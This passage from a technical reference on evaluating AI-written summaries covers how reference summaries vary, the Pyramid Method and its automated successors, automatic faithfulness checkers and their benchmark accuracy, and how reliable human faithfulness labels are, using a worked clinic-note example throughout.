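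Two competent writers can produce very different reference summaries of the same material. On average, only 15% of the distinct words in a pair of 50-word references appeared in both. The pair with the most words in common described the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but one writer put the spill at 8.4 million gallons and the other at 11.3 million. The pair with the fewest was about crashes of US military aircraft. One writer made general remarks about press coverage and investigations, while the other listed crashes by year and type of aircraft.

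Averaging removes much of this noise when the aim is to compare systems. Across 20 sets of documents, 12 systems' scores under one group of references had a correlation of 0.64 with their scores under another. In 2003, with 30 sets, the correlations were between 0.79 and 0.90. Harman and Over concluded that system rankings were fairly stable on average, but that scores for an individual set of documents were not reliable. The same problem applies to a doctor reading one summary of one chart, because there is nothing to average over.

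Casola and colleagues examined the same problem with automatic metrics, using three collections with several human-written summaries per document. They first scored each human summary against the others for the same document, and the average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 out of 100. Yet in GUMSum, a collection covering 12 genres, student raters gave the human summaries an average of 4.22 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.07 to 4.26 for four language models. A low ROUGE score may therefore mean only that two good writers made different choices.

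The researchers then picked one reference at random for each document, ranked the systems by their scores, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the rankings.

| Metric | What it uses | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Shared words | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | Shared sequence of words | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
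| METEOR | Shared words, word stems and synonyms | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | A language model's numerical representation of each word in context | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | A language model trained on human ratings | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Metrics that take some account of meaning were mostly steadier than ROUGE. BERTScore was an exception on GUMSum, where changing the references produced almost unrelated rankings. Every metric was fairly stable on DUC2004, probably because its summaries are no longer than a headline. The tau values for rankings of four systems are also coarse, since swapping two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.67.

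A stable metric can still be wrong, since one that ranked systems alphabetically would score a perfect 1 in every column. When Casola and colleagues compared the metrics with human ratings of individual summaries, they found weak correlations or none. With a single reference, BLEURT had the most stable rankings but typically correlated less well with human ratings than ROUGE did. Adding references improved the correlations on SummEval, where the systems tested predated large language models, but not on GUMSum, where language models had written the summaries.

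### The Pyramid Method

DUC treated disagreement between writers as a source of error. In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, proposed using it as a measure of importance. They argued that DUC's reliance on one reference had produced erratic scores, as low as 0.1 for some human summaries and as high as 0.5 for some machine ones. Their alternative, the Pyramid Method, gives more credit for content that more writers included. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, describe the full procedure:

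1. Several people summarize the same source at the same length.
2. Annotators look for meanings that recur across the summaries, whatever the wording. Each distinct meaning becomes a content unit, which is at most a clause long.
3. Each unit receives a weight equal to the number of summaries that express it.
4. An annotator marks which units appear in the candidate summary and adds up their weights. Dividing the total by the best total possible gives the score.

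In one of their examples, six people summarized news reports about an industrial espionage dispute between General Motors and Volkswagen. One wrote that José Ignacio López "left GM for VW", and another mentioned the "alleged recruitment" of GM's procurement chief. The annotators found the same fact in all six summaries and gave it a weight of 6. Only three writers said that he moved in March 1993, so the annotators gave the date a weight of 3. The method is named for the usual distribution of weights, which has a few units at the top that everybody includes and many at the bottom that only one person includes.

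The annotators' work is reasonably repeatable. When Nenkova and Passonneau each divided the same four summaries into units, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81. Agreement was lower, between 0.49 and 0.68, when untrained volunteers at DUC 2005 looked for the units in candidate summaries, but two volunteers' scores for the same summary differed by only about 0.06 on average.

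The method has two main scores, which differ in the number of units they allow the ideal summary:

original score = total weight of the candidate's units ÷ highest total possible with the same number of units

modified score = total weight of the candidate's units ÷ highest total possible with the average number of units in the human summaries

### A pyramid for the clinic note

Suppose four doctors summarize the clinic note from the start of this reference. Treating each of its ten facts as one unit, their choices might give these weights:

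| Weight | Units |
|---|---|
| 4 | pneumonia |
| 3 | cough and fever; doxycycline |
| 2 | age and sex; diabetes; repeat X-ray |
| 1 | metformin; penicillin reaction; smoking; temperature |

The weights add up to 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20, so the four doctors included five units each on average. Suppose an AI summary reads: "An X-ray showed pneumonia, and the doctor prescribed doxycycline. The patient is a former smoker. Her oxygen level was normal." Its four units have weights of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a total of 8. The oxygen level gets 0 because none of the doctors mentioned it.

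The best possible summary with four units would total 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12, so the original score is 8/12, or 0.67. With five units the best total is 14, so the modified score is 8/14, or 0.57.

Three different four-unit summaries could reach the maximum score of 12, because the fourth unit can be any of the three with a weight of 2. A good summary therefore doesn't have to match any one doctor's.

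The original score works like precision, since it falls when a summary includes content of little weight. Deleting the sentence about oxygen would raise it to 8/10, or 0.80. The modified score works like recall and would stay at 0.57. Nenkova and colleagues preferred the modified score after DUC 2005, where it distinguished better between systems and was less sensitive to annotators' mistakes.

Neither score involves checking the summary against the source, so the invented oxygen level affects the pyramid score in the same way as a true detail that no doctor included. A high pyramid score is evidence of good selection, but the evaluator still has to test faithfulness separately.

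### How many human summaries are enough

A pyramid made from one reference has only one level, so everything in it has the same weight. To find out how many references would give dependable scores, Nenkova and colleagues collected ten 100-word summaries for each of three sets of news articles. They scored pairs of these summaries against pyramids made from up to nine others. With one reference, a summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5, from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8 in one case, depending on whose reference they used.

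They took the nine-reference scores as the standard and treated two summaries as equally informative if their scores were within 0.06 of each other. They then counted how often smaller pyramids gave a different verdict:

| References | Equal summaries judged different | Different summaries judged equal | Better summary judged worse | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
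| 2 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The first two error columns show rates among pairs that were truly equal or truly different, so they do not add up to the total. With four or five references, reversals had almost disappeared, and most remaining errors were failures to detect a real difference. The researchers recommended four or five as the best compromise between effort and stability.

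One of the three sets, about a financial crisis at Philippine Airlines, shows how using fewer references can misrank summaries. Against a pyramid of three references, one human summary scored 0.76 and another 0.43. Against nine references, the first fell to 0.52 and the second rose to 0.63. The first summary left out four facts that at least six of the nine writers included, among them the failed negotiations with another airline, Cathay Pacific. Those facts had relatively low weights in the smaller pyramid.

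Five reference summaries may be too few for other purposes. Simone Teufel and Hans van Halteren had estimated that stable results need 20 to 30. According to Nenkova and colleagues, the estimates differ because Teufel and van Halteren wanted the whole ranking to stay nearly the same, including the order of summaries with almost identical scores. Nenkova and colleagues ignored differences below 0.06. If six systems score between 0.64 and 0.69, a new set of references could reverse their order without changing Nenkova and colleagues' conclusions.

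The error rates also depend on using nine reference summaries as the standard. The smaller pyramids used subsets of the same nine summaries, so the measured error had to reach zero at nine, whether or not nine is enough. New content was still appearing with nine summaries. Four 100-word summaries contained about 34 to 40 distinct units, and ten contained about 60.

### When popular content is not the most important

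In the clinic example, only one doctor in four mentioned the penicillin reaction, so it has the same weight as the patient's exact temperature. If the AI summary replaced the smoking with the penicillin reaction, its score would stay at 0.67. Replacing the smoking with the repeat X-ray would raise the score to 9/12, or 0.75. The summary would therefore score higher for including an appointment than for including a severe allergy. An ideal summary by this measure could include the penicillin reaction only if it had at least seven units, because six others have higher weights.

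Nenkova and colleagues state that their weights depend on the writers being equally capable and good at summarizing. On that assumption, a low weight for a severe allergy would be good evidence that it didn't matter in this case, because competent doctors would nearly always mention one that did. The assumption seems reasonable for news, where most educated readers can recognize the main events. It is less safe where one expert notices a danger that the others overlook, or where the writers have different readers in mind.

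Adding more writers would correct the weight of a fact that the first few happened to miss, as with Philippine Airlines. But if only a quarter of doctors would mention the penicillin, forty doctors would give it a weight of about 10 out of 40, and it would stay near the bottom.

An evaluator could instead weight facts by potential harm, since the scoring formula works with any weights. But someone would then have to judge how much each fact matters, and counting was meant to replace that judgement.

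### Automating the content units

The Pyramid Method also takes a lot of work. Each source needs several human-written summaries, annotators to build the pyramid from them, and more annotation for every summary being evaluated. Nenkova and Passonneau acknowledged in 2004 that large-scale use would require at least partial automation.

ROUGE is a fair substitute for pyramid scoring when ranking systems, but a poor one when judging individual summaries. At DUC 2005, the ROUGE-2 scores of 25 systems, averaged over 20 sets of documents, correlated at 0.90 with their modified pyramid scores. When Nenkova and Passonneau ranked five human summaries of the same articles by word overlap, the average correlation with the pyramid ranking was between 0.12 and 0.35, depending on the number of references.

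Later researchers have tried to automate the two main steps, dividing references into units and finding those units in a candidate. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) compared units written by people with units written by GPT-4, using the same software to look for both in the candidates. On very short news summaries, scores based on the human units had a correlation of 0.70 with full human pyramid scores for individual summaries. The correlation was 0.58 for the GPT-4 units and 0.37 for whole sentences from the reference. For ranking systems, all three had correlations above 0.9, so even whole sentences were good enough.

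*QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaced loosely defined units with questions and answers about each verb in the reference. If a reference states that a British firm developed a vaccine, one question asks who developed it and another asks what the firm developed. A summary that says the vaccine was developed but doesn't mention the firm gets partial credit. Three people judged whether each answer appeared in summaries by ten systems, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.74, about the same as in earlier studies with larger units.

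The researchers then compared automatic versions with these human judgements:

| Method | Correlation when ranking systems | Correlation when ranking summaries of one article |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written questions, GPT-4o matching | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Fully automatic | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Automating only the matching left the ranking of systems almost unchanged. The fully automatic version was barely better than ROUGE-1 at ranking summaries of the same article, even though the human scores used to judge it came from the same question-and-answer scheme.

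QAPyramid also uses a single reference, so its units have no weights. It measures more exactly how much of one person's selection a candidate contains, but loses the information about disagreement that motivated the original method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using one reference may bias the evaluation when several selections would be valid. In the clinic note example, the penicillin reaction would count fully if the one doctor who mentioned it wrote the reference, and not at all if any of the other three did.

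All of these versions need a human-written reference, which is usually missing when someone uses an AI summary. A hospital, for example, has little need for an AI summary of a chart that doctors have already summarized. Two recent methods avoid this requirement by using language models to produce the content units.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) studies long answers to search queries, which combine facts from many documents much as a summary does. For each query, GPT-4o read the relevant documents and listed up to 30 short facts, or nuggets. Each nugget was labeled "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it would be nice to have. A language model then checked which nuggets each answer contained.

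The researchers tested the method on entries to a 2024 evaluation that NIST helped run. The automatic scores agreed strongly with human ones about which systems were better, and more strongly when people had helped make the list of nuggets. Agreement was weaker on individual queries, and the researchers say it needs further work before anyone can use the scores to diagnose particular failures. Scores in DUC and QAPyramid were also more dependable for systems than for single texts.

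A fact that few writers mention can still be labelled "vital", which isn't possible when importance is measured by counting the writers who mention it. But the labels depend on who assigns them. For a query about African rulers' part in the slave trade, their wars to capture slaves were labelled "vital" in the automatic list, while their sale of war captives was labelled only "okay" in a list that people had edited.

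*SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) keeps the idea of voting but replaces the human writers with nine language models. GPT-4o-mini splits the nine summaries of an article into content units, and another program groups units with similar meanings. Each unit's weight is the size of its group. A summary's score is the sum of its units' weights divided by the square root of its length, which limits the advantage of long summaries.

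This was much more consistent than asking a model to rank the summaries directly. Over five repeated rankings, direct ranking had an alpha of 0.96 when the summaries stayed in the same order, but only 0.03 when the researchers shuffled them. SCURank, which isn't affected by the order of the summaries, had an alpha of 0.85. Wang and colleagues then trained small summarization models on SCURank's rankings. Human raters found these models' summaries more complete than those of models trained on the direct rankings.

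The raters compared finished summaries, so the experiment did not test whether the weights matched what people consider important. Nine models also provide much less evidence than nine independent writers, because models tend to keep and drop the same content. If all nine left out the penicillin reaction, it would have no weight, and a tenth summary that included it would score no higher for it.

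## Checking each statement against the source automatically

Human-written references help an evaluator judge the choice of content in a summary, but they don't establish whether that content is true to the source. Automatic checkers test this directly and need only the source and the summary, so a hospital can run them on every chart summary it produces.

### From a summary to a score

Most checkers follow the same four steps:

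1. Split the summary into sentences or atomic claims.
2. Find the part of the source that bears on each claim. Many checkers simply cut the source into chunks and compare the claim with every chunk.
3. Decide how well the source supports the claim, usually as a score from 0 to 1.
4. Combine the scores into a verdict on the whole summary.

A common formula is

summary score = average, over all claims, of each claim's highest score against any chunk

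The method uses the highest score because one supporting passage is enough. The table shows it applied to the clinic-note summary, with each line of the note treated as a chunk. The scores are illustrative.

| Claim in the summary | Closest line of the note | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is a 58-year-old woman | 1 | 0.98 |
| She has type 2 diabetes | 3 | 0.98 |
| She has had a cough and fever for three days | 2 | 0.97 |
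| An X-ray showed pneumonia in the right lower lobe | 8 | 0.98 |
| Her oxygen level was normal | 7 (her temperature) | 0.04 |
| The doctor prescribed doxycycline for seven days | 9 | 0.97 |
| She will have a repeat X-ray in six weeks | 10 | 0.96 |

The average is 5.88/7, or 0.84. If the checker accepts any average above 0.5, the summary passes despite the invented oxygen level. A stricter checker uses the lowest score, 0.04, and fails the summary. Under this conjunctive rule, one unsupported statement makes the whole summary unfaithful.

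The conjunctive rule also produces more false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of one another, it will fail a faithful seven-claim summary 30% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷). Faujdar and Kadvani tried both rules with a detector small enough to run on a laptop, comparing each summary sentence with 800-character chunks of the document. Averaging the sentence scores worked better than taking the lowest, with an AUROC of 0.683 against 0.633. Both methods needed about twenty times as much computation as a single pass over the start of the document.

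The result also depends on how much text the checker compares at a time. The summary's first sentence combines lines 1, 2 and 3 of the note, so a checker that compared whole sentences with single lines would reject it even though it is correct. Splitting the sentence into claims solves the problem here, but it wouldn't help with a claim such as "She takes only one regular medicine", which a checker can confirm only by reading the whole note.

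### Three ways to judge support

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The clinic note neither supports nor contradicts a claim about the oxygen level, but it would contradict a claim that the pneumonia was in the left lung. A checker can treat both claims as unsupported. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) traces the development of these models. SummaC, from 2022, compared single sentences from the document and the summary. AlignScore later compared longer chunks, and MiniCheck's developers trained it on faulty examples they generated with GPT-4. Entailment models can be very small. HHEM-2.1-Open, a popular one, has 110 million parameters, while MiniCheck's largest version has 7 billion.

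Question-based checkers generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source and compare those answers with the summary's. The question "How long is the course of doxycycline?" has the same answer, seven days, in both the note and the summary. "What was her oxygen level?" has the answer "normal" in the summary but no answer in the note, so the checker flags the claim. Researchers developed several of these systems around 2020, but recent comparisons mostly leave them out.

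The third option is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade the summary or one of its claims. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, used a typical prompt. They defined hallucination as information the article does not support, then asked the model for a reason and the shortest piece of text containing the first hallucination, or "none". For the clinic summary, a good judge would return "her oxygen level was normal". A judge can read the whole source at once and combine facts from different places, but it costs more to run than a small entailment model, and its verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt.

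### Accuracy on summaries that people have labelled

Researchers test checkers on summaries that human annotators have labelled faithful or unfaithful. They often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries the checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. Guessing scores 50%, no matter how rare errors are.

Tamber and colleagues ran seven entailment-type models and six language models on four labelled collections. These are the results for three of the checkers:

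| Checker | Unit it judged | AggreFact (older systems) | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench (hard cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Claims | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole summary | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | Claims | 74.3% | 73.3% | 76.9% | 60.1% | 71.2% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | Whole summary | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
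| GPT-4o | Claims | 75.9% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 65.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o | Whole summary | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o had the highest average of any method, at 77.4%. Suppose a checker correctly classifies 77% of both faithful and unfaithful summaries, and 100 of every 1,000 summaries are unfaithful. It will catch 77 of the unfaithful summaries and miss 23. It will also wrongly flag 207 of the 900 faithful ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings will be correct.

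Scores on *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) are low partly because its creators chose articles whose summaries five popular detectors had disagreed about. They saw little value in paying experts to label obvious errors. The collection has 75 passages, each summarized by ten language models. Annotators marked a hallucination as unwanted, as benign if common knowledge supported it, or as questionable if people might reasonably disagree. The best method Bao and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. For most detectors, over 70% of mistakes were of the worst kind, accepting a summary that contained an unwanted hallucination.

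It is unclear how much splitting a summary into claims helps. Bao and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points when either of two methods split the summaries first than when it judged them whole. When Tamber and colleagues retested GPT-4o on FaithBench without the benign and questionable cases, the advantage shrank or vanished, depending on the prompt. On the other three collections, GPT-4o did better with whole summaries. Small entailment models gained most from splitting on the hard cases. AlignScore's larger version rose from 50.3% to 62.8% on FaithBench when it judged claims.

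Tamber and colleagues got much better results by showing the judge other summaries of the same article in which human annotators had marked the hallucinations. With nine such examples, their method, FaithJudge, raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 68.8% to 84.0%. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. The method is useful for comparing new models on a fixed set of articles, but it doesn't help a clinic check a summary of a new patient note, because no one has annotated other summaries of that note.

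### How well checkers transfer to new material

A developer can train a checker to do very well on one kind of summary, but it often does poorly on other kinds. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested seven checkers on 6,461 examples, just over half of them summaries, from six existing collections. For five of the checkers, they measured how well each marked the unsupported words. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall on those words.

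| Checker | FaithBench | RAGTruth summaries | Older systems' summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| LettuceDetect, also trained on RAGTruth | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| PsiloQA, trained on answers to questions | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Huang and Lane attribute the pattern to each checker's training data. Hallucinations were rare in the RAGTruth summaries, so a model trained on them marks too little elsewhere. In PsiloQA's training data, 96% of the examples contained a hallucination, so a model trained on it marks too much. This hardly affects its score on the older summaries, where annotators had marked almost half of all words as unsupported, but lowers its score badly on RAGTruth, where they had marked 3%. A hospital buying a checker with a high published score therefore needs to know what kind of text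 it was tested on.

GPT-5-mini was the most consistent across the six kinds of task, and letting it reason before answering raised its average F1 from 0.43 to 0.50. At the coarser job of identifying faulty sentences, it had the best average across tasks (0.69), though MiniCheck did slightly better on summaries (0.74 to 0.73). GPT-5-mini found at least part of 75% of the hallucinated passages in the benchmark. Some of the rest may not be real misses, since GPT-5.4, which Huang and Lane used to classify them, attributed 64% to mistakes in the human labels.

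Atasoy and colleagues had people settle such disputes. They ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older collections of news summaries, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. When the two models and the original label did not all agree, two members of the research team decided which answer was correct.

| | QAGS-C, original labels | QAGS-C, after review | SummEval, original labels | SummEval, after review |
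|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | about 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | about 90.7% |

These percentages are plain accuracy, which makes the SummEval figures look better than they are. Only 18.4% of its summaries had originally been labelled unfaithful, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored 81.6%. The review also favoured the models. The reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding, and when they could not agree, the models cast two of the five deciding votes. The reviewers examined only 100 of the 242 disputed SummEval cases and extrapolated to the rest. If both models agreed with a wrong original label, nobody looked at the summary again. The study gives good reason to think that benchmarks understate how well language models detect hallucinations, but its revised figures are probably too high.

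None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

### Long documents

The second step, finding the relevant passage, is much harder in a chart with hundreds of pages. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) combined eight labelled collections, with average source lengths ranging from about 770 to 7,600 words. They compared giving GPT-4o the whole source at once with giving GPT-4o or MiniCheck one document or section at a time and keeping the highest score.

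Average balanced accuracy was 64.1% for GPT-4o with the full source and 63.3% for both checkers when they were given the source in pieces. With the full source, GPT-4o scored 80.1% on medical papers but 52.2%, close to guessing, on sets of news articles. MiniCheck scored 59.6% with its usual method of cutting text into fixed lengths, nearly four points lower than when the text was split at the boundaries between documents.

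The order of the documents affected GPT-4o's verdicts even when it should have made no difference. In one collection of news articles that were originally in random order, sorting them by similarity to the summary changed balanced accuracy by up to 7.8 points. That collection has only 90 summaries, so a few changed verdicts could produce a gap this large, but Wan and colleagues found smaller shifts in all five collections they reordered. They recommend checking each document separately so that the order cannot matter.

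They used MiniCheck in this way to study summaries by eight language models. The summaries tended to be more faithful to documents at the beginning or end of the input than to those in the middle. A checker that is often wrong about individual summaries can still reveal a pattern across hundreds of them, as long as its mistakes are not concentrated in the same places.

### When counting words is good enough

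Simple methods sometimes perform about as well as sophisticated ones. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied one-line "highlights" that a language model had written from hotel descriptions for the travel site trivago. About 20 people checked each of 120 highlights for errors, and the researchers measured how well automatic scores tracked the share of people who saw one.

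| Method | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| Newer entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Share of the highlight's words found in the description | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| LaBSE, a measure of overall similarity in meaning | 0.12 |
| Older entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

Word overlap did almost as well as the best model, and the two entailment models were at opposite ends of the table. Word overlap suits hotel highlights because they are short and stay close to the description, so an invented detail usually adds new words. For example, one highlight that the researchers planted as a test praised the views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. The oxygen level in the clinic summary would also stand out, because the words "oxygen" and "level" appear nowhere in the note.

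Word overlap with the source is poor at detecting errors that reuse the source's vocabulary. Faujdar and Kadvani tested it on summaries in which ChatGPT had made subtle factual changes, and it had an AUROC of only 0.563. If the clinic summary wrongly put the pneumonia in the left lower lobe, only one word of the sentence would be missing from the note.

Schmidtová and colleagues also asked language models to mark the errors in 496 highlights. GPT-4o marked 556 errors, often with nonsensical reasons, while two groups of people marked about 320 each. Gemma 3 marked 178, and o3-mini marked very few, but accurately. When told to be more lenient and shown an example of a correct highlight, the models marked more errors. The researchers concluded that people should not yet trust LLM judges with this task. The human marks were a weak standard, though, because only 24% of the crowd workers passed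 the attention checks. On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with each group's about as much as the groups' marks overlapped with each other.

Anyone choosing a checker would do better to test several on a few dozen of their own labelled examples than to rely on a method's reputation.

### Hallucination leaderboards

Public leaderboards use automatic checkers to rank language models. The software company Vectara, which developed HHEM, runs one of the best known. It asks each model to summarize more than 7,700 articles, each in at most a fifth of its length, using only the information given. A commercial version of HHEM then scores each summary, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. If a model refuses to summarize an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the model's hallucination rate and reports the share of articles the model summarized.

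When Vectara launched this version in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several stronger models did worse, including Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

Such percentages include the checker's own mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries, a model that never hallucinated would still have a rate of 3%. The percentages also depend on how much each model writes, because one wrong claim is enough for a summary to count as hallucinated. If two models each get one claim in a hundred wrong, but one writes three claims per summary and the other writes fifteen, their hallucination rates will be about 3% and 14%. Vectara reports average summary length, which helps readers spot this, but not how much of each article's important content the summaries cover.

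The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their hallucination rates. FaithBench's human annotators ranked ten models in nearly the same order as Vectara's earlier leaderboard, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 when every kind of hallucination is counted. Yet the detectors did little better than chance on individual summaries when checked against the same annotations.

### Why claim checking cannot detect omissions

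Suppose an editor deletes the oxygen level from the clinic summary. The note supports all six remaining claims, so the summary scores 6/6. If the editor also deletes the pneumonia, it scores 5/5. If only "She will have a repeat X-ray in six weeks" is left, it scores 1/1. All of these versions omit the penicillin reaction, which doesn't affect the score.

This happens because the verdict on each claim depends only on that claim and the source. Deleting one claim doesn't change the verdicts on the others, so a completely faithful summary keeps its perfect score however much an editor removes. Under the conjunctive rule, deletion can never lower any summary's score, because the score is that of the lowest-scoring claim, and removing claims cannot make that minimum lower.

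When a summary contains an error, deleting a supported claim lowers the share of claims that are supported. In the original seven-claim summary, the score falls from 6/7 to 5/6. The drop is the same whether the deleted claim is the pneumonia or the X-ray appointment, so we can't tell from it whether the deleted fact mattered.

A better model would not catch the omission, since even a perfect checker would return 6/6. Question-based checkers also miss it when their questions are generated from the summary, because none will be about an allergy the summary leaves out. An LLM judge that reads the whole note could notice the missing penicillin allergy, but it is usually prompted to look only for unsupported information. Looking for missing information as well is a different task, because the judge would have to decide what is important.

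*Focus On Facts* expresses the difference in terms of sets. If F(T) is the set of facts in a text T, a faithful summary has to satisfy

F(summary) ⊆ F(source)

"A person in an orange shirt reaching up" therefore supports "A person is reaching up", even though the second sentence omits the shirt. The *Focus On Facts* model instead learned the stricter condition F(summary) = F(source), which every real summary fails. After that training, its scores correlated only very weakly with experts' consistency ratings, and their correlation with the experts' relevance ratings fell from 0.41 to 0.12. The training also squeezed most similarity scores into a narrow, high range, which may explain part of both declines.

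### True statements that mislead

Some omissions change the meaning of what remains. The clinic note records that penicillin made the patient's throat swell shut in 2019, so it fully supports the statement "She took penicillin in 2019". A doctor who read only that statement would probably conclude that she tolerates the drug.

Missing qualifiers have a similar effect. If a trial found that a drug worked in adults under 50, the sentence "The drug worked" is true in a narrow sense, but many readers will take it to apply to everyone. Such cases are difficult for checkers. In Huang and Lane's analysis of the passages that GPT-5-mini missed, overgeneralization was the largest category after labelling mistakes, at 14%. Schmidtová and colleagues gave annotators a separate label, "misleading", for information taken out of context. The annotators applied it to 19% of the hotel highlights, though many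 of their marks were mistaken.

Splitting a summary into claims can make the problem worse by separating a statement from its conditions. "The drug worked, but only in adults under 50" might become "The drug worked" and "The effect was limited to adults under 50". The checker would then judge the first claim on its own, which is broader than what the summary said. To catch the sentence about penicillin, a checker would have to work out what a doctor is likely to conclude from it and test that conclusion against the note.

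## How reliable human labels of faithfulness are

The accuracy of an automatic checker is measured by how often it agrees with human labels, so the figure is only as reliable as those labels. In *Verify with Caution*, a study of how checkers fail, Godbole and Jia (2025) list as a limitation their assumption that the human labels in a popular collection of benchmarks are accurate and largely unambiguous. Researchers who have tested that assumption have found wrong labels, as well as summaries for which no single label is right.

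### What annotators miss

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) compares labels from several groups of people on the same summaries. Language models wrote three summaries of each of 32 amateur short stories from Reddit. Online task workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled 97% of the summaries faithful, freelancers on Upwork labeled 64% faithful, and the researchers themselves labeled 45% faithful. Someone with only the Mechanical Turk labels would have concluded that the models rarely made mistakes.

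The researchers then compared three more careful procedures:

1. **Sentence labels.** Three freelancers labelled every sentence. A summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
2. **Expert labels.** Three of the researchers labelled each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they all agreed.
3. **Model-assisted labels.** GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary, and three other freelancers decided whether each one was real. The researchers later removed the false alarms.

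The sentence labels had a kappa of 0.85 (in a version for more than two raters), which most researchers would accept as proof of quality. These labels marked 35 summaries as unfaithful. When the researchers merged the results of all three procedures, the number of unfaithful summaries rose to 60, and the share of faithful ones fell from 63.5% to 37.5%. The experts initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries, and even after discussion they missed 11 unfaithful ones that the sentence labels had caught.

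Each procedure also found unfaithful summaries that the other two missed. The sentence labels found two, the experts found four and the model-assisted method found six. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband calls her a "Karen". The summary attributed the insult to the man himself, and only the model-assisted method caught the error.

High agreement therefore doesn't mean that annotators have found every error, because they may all overlook the same one. Short stories are a hard test because so much of their meaning is implied, but later studies have also found many wrong labels in easier material.

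### Audits with newer models

Several teams have since used language models to find suspicious labels and people to decide whether they are wrong. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had a model suggest as many errors as it could in short news summaries, then checked each suggestion themselves. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their sources, 128 contained errors. Across the whole collection, known errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. The researchers discarded 181 examples because they could not decide whether the suggested errors were real.

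Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 statements from 14 benchmarks, some of them about summaries. They used language models to flag 344 labels as doubtful, and two people reviewed each one. They concluded that 117 of the labels were wrong, 159 of the statements were ambiguous, and the models were mistaken in the other 68 cases. The researchers warn against applying these rates to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and rebalanced the data first.

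Human labels can be too harsh as well as too lenient. Seo and colleagues corrected 117 labels and removed the ambiguous statements, yet the number of statements labelled "supported" rose. More than half of the corrections must therefore have changed "unsupported" to "supported".

Atasoy and colleagues also found errors in both directions. In 63 of the disputed SummEval cases they reviewed, both of their models disagreed with the original label, and the human reviewers sided with the models in 55. They changed 34 of those labels from faithful to unfaithful and 21 from unfaithful to faithful. The overly harsh labels come partly from SummEval's rule that a summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency.

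These audits can correct a label only if a model's judgment differs from it, and models miss some errors too. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that the errors models missed most often were additions that were true but absent from the source, such as the name of an asteroid that the article didn't identify. When annotators replaced such additions with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the replacements. It had apparently missed the originals because they matched facts from its training data. An annotator who knows the same fact may also overlook the addition, and then the audit won't correct the label.

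### Whether annotators apply the conjunctive rule

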